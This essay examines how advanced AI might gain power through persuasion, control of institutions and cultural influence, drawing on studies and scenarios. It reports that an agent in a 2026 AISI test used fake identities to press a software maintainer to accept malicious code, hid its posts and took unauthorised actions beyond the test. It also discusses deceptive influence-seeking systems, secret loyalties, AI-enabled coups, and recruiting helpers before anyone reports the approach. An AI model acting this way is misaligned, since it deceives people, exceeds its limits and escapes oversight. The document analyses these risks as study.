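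| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but their claims tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

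False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot designed only to persuade, using the most persuasive features of the experiments, could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

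Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds about well-known candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one candidate or the other before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and Scientific American reports about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

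In the United States, Rand told the magazine, the chatbots moved people by a couple of points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. He said this was not a huge effect, but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after people talked to a chatbot that supported her. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect on preferences lasted more than a month.

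Facts also mattered in Canada, where the chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid them. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots therefore had an effect without hiding their purpose, though people may still not have noticed errors and omissions in what they were told.

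### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

None of these results shows whether the chatbots were more persuasive than a skilled person would have been. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

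| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

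The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The AI's lead, estimated separately for each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers found no evidence that any individual debater, canvasser or member of the public did better than the AI.

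The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI systems used the familiar method of giving reasons and evidence, but gave much more in the same time, so the experiment gives no sign that they had discovered a better way to influence people.

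In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. The AI could therefore change what people did as well as what they said they believed, though donating at most £1 is a very small sacrifice.

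The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The decay does not seem to be steady. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, whereas about 14% of the AI's effect remained. This comparison uses different experiments and models, but it suggests that a conversation can leave a small, lasting change after most of its effect has gone.

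There are other reasons for caution. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the humans had to type everything. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and people may be more convincing face to face. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation of about 15 minutes, which most voters would never do.

### Whether there are techniques nobody has found

A superintelligence could also use methods that were not tested in these experiments. The stronger claim is that it would discover techniques that humans have never met and so have no defence against. People who find this plausible sometimes point to image-recognition programs, which can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. Nobody would have guessed those changes by looking at the picture. Researchers found them by calculating how the program responds to each small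 alteration and trying again whenever an attempt failed. If human judgement has similar weak points, a superintelligence might find them.

The analogy has a gap. A researcher can copy an image-recognition program, examine every connection in it, and reset it after each attempt. Nobody can do this with a person, who remembers the last attempt and may tell somebody about it. A superintelligence would need another way to learn what works.

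One possibility is a detailed model of each individual. Let e(i, m) be the effect of message m on person i. A persuader who sends everybody the same message can at best achieve

max over m of [average over i of e(i, m)],

while one who chooses the best message for each person can achieve

average over i of [max over m of e(i, m)].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. The difference between them depends on how much people vary in what persuades them, and would be zero if the same message worked best on everyone. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute whether this variation is large enough for targeting to be useful, although most accept that targeting works.

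Experiments have so far found only small gains from personalising messages. In the 2025 British experiments, the benefit was 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in the British experiments were given only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A system with access to years of somebody's private messages would have far more information. The experiments are decent evidence against a large benefit from crude targeting, but they provide little evidence about targeting based on that much detail.

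A superintelligence could also learn from millions of simultaneous conversations. The closest test of this is the second model in the 2025 experiments, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose the best of about 12 replies added 2.3 points for open-source models. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. A perfect judge choosing from a million replies would then gain only about three times as much, or roughly 7 points.

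This calculation depends on the bell curve. A new technique would be a reply that worked far better than the curve predicts, and a system that only chooses among ordinary replies might never find one. Trials are also most useful for learning about common events. A chatbot can find out thousands of times a day whether its users liked an answer, but it could not practise a million times on generals asked to disobey an order.

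### What long relationships with chatbots do

The experiments involved a single conversation, or at most a few. Some people talk to the same chatbot every day, and the 2026 study did not establish whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or only keep it from fading.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without reading users' messages directly. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for signs that a conversation could harm someone by leading them to form inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "situational disempowerment". It concerns one person in one situation, so it is much narrower than humanity's lasting loss of influence over its future.

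The differences show in the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person might come to believe that the forest is only scrubland. They might know the facts but feel pressed into deciding that the forest does not matter. Or they might care about the forest but send in an AI-written comment that does not express their view.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote sequences of romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and users appeared to send them almost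 unchanged. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In the transcripts that did, a few users acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted. One of them wrote "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, though this might be because different people were sending ratings.

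The study is mainly useful as evidence about who might be open to influence. It does not show that an AI system can make a typical user do whatever it wants, since many of these users had asked to be told what to do and nothing suggests that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. If the rate of one in a thousand conversations also held for users, a service with 100 million users would have 100,000 such people. A system seeking obedient helpers could look for people who were already dependent and would not have to make anyone so.

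### Changing many minds

Winning an election or turning a whole population against its government requires large average effects, which the evidence suggests are hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a review of 59 randomised experiments on American political advertisements, in which the effects were small regardless of the message, sender or audience. The usual explanation is that people have firm opinions, pay little attention and hear from both sides.

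A chatbot does better in a conversation, but it must first get people to have one. Suppose that a tenth of voters talk to a chatbot that supports one candidate, that this raises the candidate's share among them by the 5 points seen for Carney, and that a third of the effect lasts until the election. The candidate gains

0.1 × 5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17 percentage points

overall. With the American figure of 2.1 points, the gain would be 0.07. That could decide a very close election, but not most others, and the opposing side could use chatbots too. A system that spoke to nearly everyone every day could do much more, but then it would already have unusual power over what people hear.

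Making models larger may not help much either. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 15 points would take over a billion times as much computation. The estimate is uncertain for commercial models, where size had no reliable effect. But training the same model differently added 3.5 points, so computation is a poor measure of how fast persuasiveness can improve. A trend among chatbots that use similar methods also cannot show whether a much more capable system would find a different method.

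The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a more general reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are not gullible, because anyone who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit. People compare new claims with what they already think and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Mercier finds that propaganda, advertising and religious preaching mostly fail unless they tell people what they are already inclined to believe. Nazi radio broadcasts, for example, increased hostility to Jews where antisemitism was already strong, but not where it had been weak.

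Some evidence suggests that people judge AI systems in the same way. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to persuade people out of misconceptions about economics when they had been led to think it was politically biased. But people can only be vigilant in this way if they have something to check a claim against. In the 2026 study, participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how many of its claims were inaccurate. Mercier may be right that people rarely give up strong convictions, but they may still accept dozens of false details about a policy they have never thought about.

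AI assistants could supply some of the missing checks. Nobody can look up 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but another AI system could, and it could also point out what the first one had omitted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that alerts people to manipulative tactics in a language model's replies. Telling people that a message comes from an AI is probably not enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. An assistant is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. If the persuading and checking systems were copies of the same model, or had reason to cooperate, trusting the checker would leave the user worse off.

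### Winning over a few people

Most of these objections matter much less if a system needs only a few helpers. An average shift of 2 points could mean that nearly everyone ignored the message and a few people changed their lives because of it. Campaign experiments also measure the effects of messages sent to crowds, so they don't show how months of attention would affect one engineer with access to a data centre.

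If each person has a probability q of agreeing to help, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n people agrees is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Even if only one person in a hundred would agree to help, a system that approached 300 people would have a 95% chance of recruiting at least one. It could keep approaching different people until one agreed. An election campaign can't rely on this method because it needs the support of half the electorate.

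The difficulty is that every approach may also expose the system. Suppose that each person reports it with probability d, and otherwise does nothing if they do not agree. The chance of finding a helper before anyone makes a report is

q ÷ (q + d).

If one person in a hundred would help and five in a hundred would report the approach, the chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is only 17%. If people are equally likely to do either, the chance is 50%. Here persuasiveness matters less than whether people recognise a suspicious request, know where to report it, and get a response. One report might achieve nothing if the recipient took the request for ordinary spam.

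The system's odds are also much worse when it needs particular people. If three officials must each approve an action, and it has a 30% chance of winning over any one of them, its chance of winning over all three is under 3%. Mercier's argument is also stronger here, because people in important jobs usually have training, colleagues to consult and a lot to lose. They could also have an AI assistant that checks unusual requests. None of the experiments measured whether an AI could persuade such a person to take a serious risk.

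A system might avoid having to persuade people by hiring them. Freelance programmers and couriers often work for clients they have never met, and they could do the system's work without believing anything strange or agreeing to betray anyone. The system would need money and a plausible identity, and it would have to divide the work so that nobody could tell what it was for. Human fraudsters and spies have long used this method, and evidence about political persuasion is hardly relevant to it. Banks that check who their customers are and workers who ask what a job is for would be better obstacles than resistance to persuasion.

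### The agent that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to win over one particular person during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI was measuring how well several models could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, and in ten of them agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

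In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, apparently to complete its challenge. The project's maintainers had to approve any change, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities, and used these to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under another name. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

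The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security team then noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several attempts nearly succeeded.

This case meets all four of the conditions that Carroll and colleagues discuss. Solving the challenge was the agent's incentive, and it adapted its plan when people resisted. The fake identities hid who was asking, and the code was harmful. It was also deception, since the identities were meant to convince the maintainer that several independent people wanted the change, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

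It is less clear how much this reveals about the agent's willingness to harm people. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of a test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to think the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

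Human attackers had already used much the same technique as the agent on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Several apparently fake accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to share control of the project. He shared it with a helpful newcomer, who added a hidden back door in 2024. An engineer discovered the back door by chance while investigating why his computer was slow, before most systems had installed the compromised version. A system that can run such campaigns against thousands of projects at once does not need to be more persuasive than the XZ attackers, as long as one maintainer agrees to share control and nobody looks closely at the code.

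## Control of institutions

*Institutional power* is the ability to direct organisations such as firms, agencies, armies and courts. It can come from money, from an office that carries the right to give orders, from control over the information an organisation acts on, or from the organisation's dependence on something only the power-holder can supply. An adviser who chooses which reports reach a minister may affect a decision more than the minister does, and so may the only company able to keep the ministry's computers running. AI systems generally cannot hold office or own property in their own right, but they already supply information, and organisations can come to depend on them.

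Most people could lose control of their institutions in three ways. An AI system could deceive the people who run them, a small group could use AI to seize control for itself, or people could keep handing over decisions until they could no longer take them back. Definitions of AI takeover, such as the one in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), cover deception by a system but not a coup by people whose AI does exactly as they ask. A test that catches deceptive systems would not help against a coup that uses an honest one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the gradual handover as unintentional and as involving many agents instead of one.

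### Control by deception

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how deception might begin. Developers train a system by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. Suppose one variation seeks influence for its own sake and understands that good scores lead to deployment. It will score well as long as that is useful to it, so its scores look the same as those of a system that simply does its job.

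Christiano did not know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence. He worried that far more goals lead to influence-seeking than match what the designers intended. But training also changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it was able to fake it.

An influence-seeking system would begin by being useful. It might earn money for its owners, or give officials sound advice so that they consulted it more. Choosing systems that seem trustworthy would not exclude it, because seeming trustworthy would then be the best way to gain influence. Overseers also have to out-think the systems they check. As those systems improved, the overseers would need AI to do the checking, and that AI could also be seeking influence.

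The danger becomes acute once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, a system that misbehaves loses its position, but afterwards nobody may be able to remove it. Christiano thought such a failure would probably come during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster, when recovery is hardest. It might also happen quietly, with military leaders finding that an order has no effect and that their emergency response doesn't work either.

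One reader commented that such stories lead people to imagine a takeover without robot armies. To dispossess people against their will, AI systems would have to control force that people could not overcome. It is therefore worth watching how much of an army or police force can operate without human soldiers and officers.

Cooperation among systems from rival developers is as doubtful here as in Karnofsky's scenario, but Christiano's mass failure needs less of it, because once a few failures have caused a crisis, each remaining system may do better by taking what it can. There is little evidence of patient deception, though. The agent that pressed a software maintainer shows that a system can attempt deception without being told to, but it was trying to finish a test, and people soon saw through it. Christiano's systems would have to behave well for years while they waited, and nobody has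 documented a deployed system doing that.

### Seizure by a small group

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. People who seize power have always depended on many others who could refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence, even in established democracies, and describes three mechanisms.

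A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse, so the plot's chance of success would be close to the chance that a single copy obeys. But a system that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than ten commanders, because plotters could not win over its copies one at a time. Whether the system helped or blocked a plot would depend largely on who could change its instructions.

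Armies are still far from replacing the people who fight and maintain the machines. But a coup may need only enough force to hold a capital for a few days, so the risk could arise well before armies are fully automated.

The head of an AI company could have a system trained with a hidden loyalty to him, so that it passes every test and then serves him once a government or army has deployed it. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out. It predicts that executives will be most tempted when capabilities are advancing suddenly, and it cites the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings about unaccountable power.

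Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the closest precedent. Its engineers installed software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. The cars passed for years, until outside researchers measured their exhaust on the road. So a company can hide what its software does from a regulator, and people who test differently can discover it. The comparison is weaker on motive, because employees who keep quiet about emissions cheating might still report a plan to overthrow the government.

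A few officials or executives could keep the best AI systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a group that withheld its newest systems for a year would have AI that could complete tasks eight times as long as everyone else's could. Close competition between developers makes such a long lead harder to keep, but a government could still create one by merging the leading projects or taking control of them.

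*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself, and rejects the view that solving alignment would settle everything else. The dangers can also combine, because a human takeover that relies on AI could create very favourable conditions for a misaligned system. In a discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that people who seize power with AI must trust it to carry out the takeover, while having few humans available to keep it in check.

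### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or a scheming machine. It argues that institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes, staff the police and obey most laws without coercion. Even dictators need human guards. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

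AI could gradually remove institutions' need for people. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that lets its AI systems decide. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire a person, but have few such obligations when they use AI. If people expect machines to take over an occupation, they also have less reason to train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

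Governments face similar pressures from rival states. Without making any foolish or malicious decision, they could raise money by taxing AI profits, replace police officers who might refuse an order, and use AI to draft laws too complicated for anyone to read unaided.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even become richer, but have less and less say. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Disempowerment could look like success at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, a technology that reduced the share somewhat would raise pay, and workers would have little reason to object.

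### A state that no longer lives on wages

A simple budget shows what happens to people's leverage. Let L be the share of national income that people earn as wages, t the tax rate on wages, and k the tax rate on all other income. The proportion of revenue that comes from wages is

tL ÷ (tL + k(1 − L)).

Suppose the state taxes wages at 40% and other income at 20%, and that AI makes the economy ten times as large. The table compares a future in which total wages stay the same with one in which they halve.

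| | Today | AI economy, same wages | AI economy, half the wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Other income | 40 | 940 | 970 |
| Tax revenue | 32 | 212 | 206 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 11% | 6% |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers stop for a year | 38% | 6% | 3% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Today a general strike on this scale would cripple the government. The true loss would be larger than 38%, because much machinery would also stand idle. In the AI economy the government could wait out the strike, with a budget more than six times as large as before.

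The last row complicates Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that the state will lose both its interest in citizens' skills and its fear of their protests. If wages hold up, making workers more productive brings in as much extra revenue as before, so the state's financial reason to educate people weakens only if wages fall or schooling stops raising them. People's power to withhold something the state needs, however, weakens as soon as their share shrinks, even if they are no poorer.

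With these tax rates, however, wages supply less than half of revenue only when they fall below a third of national income, and less than a tenth only when they fall to about 5%. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that creating new tasks for people can raise labour's share of income from about 40% to about 60%. Even at 40%, wages would provide 57% of the revenue in this example. The danger therefore depends on AI doing nearly all the work, including most of the new jobs it creates. A superintelligence would meet that condition for cognitive work, but for physical work it would also need many robots.

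Oil-rich countries are the usual evidence for how governments behave when they do not need to tax their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money generously on their citizens while giving them little political power. These two cases suggest that a rich state may look after people it does not need without letting them negotiate the terms.

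Norway, the standard counterexample, is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund which, according to *Resolving the automation paradox*, plausibly benefits most of its citizens. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work and serve in its army and courts. No oil state shows what happens when a government can do without its people's labour as well as their taxes.

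### Votes and property

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations through which AI agents could hold resources. It responds to the worry about human disempowerment by saying that people will keep the legal power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The example of pensioners seems to support this view, since they do little paid work and yet few politicians dare to ignore them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that formal authority can remain after real power has moved. Whenever institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive, people get less practice at exercising it, and eventually they lack the expertise to contest the machines' decisions. A comment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely, if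 ever, kept their political power, citing the European aristocracy. Pensioners are a poor counterexample because they belong to families and parties full of workers. However, many aristocrats lost their power over generations and kept comfortable lives, so their example is not a frightening one.

Property is another possible protection. If people owned the companies that owned the AI systems, they could live on dividends. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues against this by pointing to landowners, whom industrialists quickly overtook because factories earned far more than farmland. Suppose that 99% of wealth is in old kinds of property growing at 3% a year and 1% is in new kinds growing at 30%. After twenty years, the owners of the new kinds would have more than half of the total. Broad investment funds would protect people only if they could buy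 into the new businesses before most of the growth had happened.

Many of the owners might also live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that if AI companies gain pricing power or take a rising share of output, the foreign-owned share of a country's capital stock rises towards 100%. The government could tax their profits, but in the simulation output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level once the supply of AI responds to the tax.

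Human owners also have to keep real control over what they own. A guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast compared future human owners with kings who lost absolute power and became figureheads. The guest thought people's property rights might still survive, partly because keeping humans alive would be very cheap.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive suggests that owning property would give AI systems a reason to help, because they would risk their own security by taking everyone else's. Guive concedes that this works only when they would lose more than they gained by abandoning the existing rules. A single system that had overtaken the whole of civilisation would have no other owners to alarm, so the protection is weakest against the kind of superintelligence discussed here.

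Some critics think that people will refuse to give AI systems strong property rights until they can trust them. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if such assumptions didn't fail completely, but expected the one about AI rights to fail first.

### How the economy and the state reinforce each other

One institution can restrain another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. AI companies with far larger profits could do the same to protect their freedom to replace people, and replacing people would make them richer still. A government that depended on those profits for its budget and its defence would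 have good reason to let them.

Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them with money from AI profits, nobody goes hungry, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it for income. This gives the state more power over them when they have the least to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy now serves people only for as long as the state does.

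Large-scale delegation to AI systems would be hard to reverse. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to AI systems equivalent to 100 billion employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system would be strong enough to stop anyone who tried to undo the change. He added that if the AI systems are counted as people, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose undoing it.

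AI that does what its users want might prevent this. A citizen's assistant could read a long bill overnight, find the clause that harms her and explain how to oppose it. She could also ask it whether people like her were losing influence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI advisers will help significantly, but that the speed of human thought and institutional timetables will still limit good decision-making. The ministry and the company that wrote the bill would also have assistants, probably better ones. Everyone would have a better advocate, but their bargaining positions would still be unequal. Such AI is most useful early on, while citizens can still remove a government that ignores them.

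### Christiano's slow failure

Besides influence-seeking systems, *What failure looks like* describes a slower failure that resembles gradual disempowerment. Trial and error is very good at improving what people can measure quickly, but much worse at improving what they really want. For example, police chiefs can measure reported crimes more easily than they can prevent crime. With weak tools, lower figures usually mean somewhat safer streets. Much more powerful tools might lower the figures by suppressing complaints and hiding evidence of failure. Similarly, investors could see their wealth rise on paper while advisers manipulated them into believing their money was changing the world.

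Christiano expected people to notice and correct many of these problems for a time, until the corrections became too complicated for human reasoning. There might be no single moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano's account describes what happens if nobody can make AI systems follow their users' intent. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could be disempowered even if every system did follow it, because the systems would obey organisations that no longer needed most people. For example, every company's system could faithfully carry out a plan to cut the company's wage bill, leaving no employer in need of workers.

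### Whether institutions would adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People organise, rebel and change their minds, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička likewise expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology itself does.

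This is a good reason to doubt that any path to disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since conflict can also push governments to automate their armies and police sooner. Adaptation also takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Institutions have had decades to adapt to earlier technologies. Employers and governments still needed people during that time, so strikes and protests could force changes. Whether institutions would adapt to AI depends on how much of that leverage people still had when they decided to use it.

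### Decisions already delegated

People can hand a decision to a machine without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Known cases from 2025 and 2026 can be judged by how much of this people kept.

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It sold some goods below cost and lost money. People carried out the physical work and could end the trial at any time, so Anthropic had delegated business decisions without losing control.

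A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had more serious consequences. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in June 2025 that a programmer on the government's cost-cutting team had used AI to identify contracts for cancellation. The program read only the opening part of each contract and badly misjudged what many of them were worth. The department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts the program had listed. Officials still made the final decisions, and the programmer said people should check the results. But a list can shape decisions even when nobody has to follow it, especially if the people checking it are in a hurry.

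In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help judge whether it should pay for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money saved, which gives them a reason to favour refusals. The government can end the trial, and a qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse. This safeguard depends on whether clinicians have the time and independence to disagree with the software.

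Albania went furthest in formally giving an AI a government post. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella minister for public procurement and said that it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. The official decree made Rama responsible for Diella. He therefore kept the legal power, and probably gained some, since an artificial minister cannot resign in protest or build a political following.

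Military uses are harder to judge because armies publish little about them. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports that armed forces already use AI for surveillance, targeting and autonomous operations, and that states depend on infrastructure that private companies control. A government that could not fight without one company's software might be unable to cancel the contract and replace the system during a war, though these findings do not show that commanders have lost control of their weapons.

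## Influence on culture

Institutions also depend on attitudes that officials do not control. A court can restrain a government only while most people would be shocked if the government ignored the court's rulings, and people learn that attitude more from parents, teachers and newspapers than from laws. *Culture* means the beliefs, norms, language and practices that people pass to one another. An AI system that changed a society's culture could change what people wanted from their institutions, and might never need to deceive or overthrow anyone.

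### How culture changes

In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues divide cultural change into three processes. *Variation* produces different ideas and practices, *transmission* passes them from one person to another, and *selection* spreads some in place of others. All three shifted greatly in Europe between 1300 and 1600, as gunpowder arrived from China, printing made copying cheap, and scholars took a new interest in Classical ideas.

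A persuader changes one person's mind, and in the political experiments described earlier most of the effect faded within months. Cultural influence depends on what people go on to tell others, so a small bias can grow. Suppose that a share x of the population holds some belief, and that people pass it on a little more readily than its rival, so that the odds x/(1 − x) grow by a fraction s each year. After t years

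odds = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ.

For the belief to spread from 10% of people to 90%, its odds must grow 81-fold. That takes about 90 years if the odds grow by 5% a year, and about 11 years if they grow by 50%. This can happen without anyone winning an argument, because children can grow up with the more common view. But the bias has to last that long, and fashions often reverse.

AI can affect the variation, transmission and selection of culture. Recommendation algorithms already influence selection by deciding which posts and songs people see. Chatbots influence transmission when they explain a subject or rewrite someone's letter. The board game Go is the clearest case of AI affecting variation. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Professionals' decisions had hardly improved since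 1950, but they improved suddenly after that match.

Go players had a strong reason to keep what they learned, because it won games. In other fields, new ideas may not last. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which people copied an AI system's unintuitive but better solution to a problem, but later learners did not adopt it.

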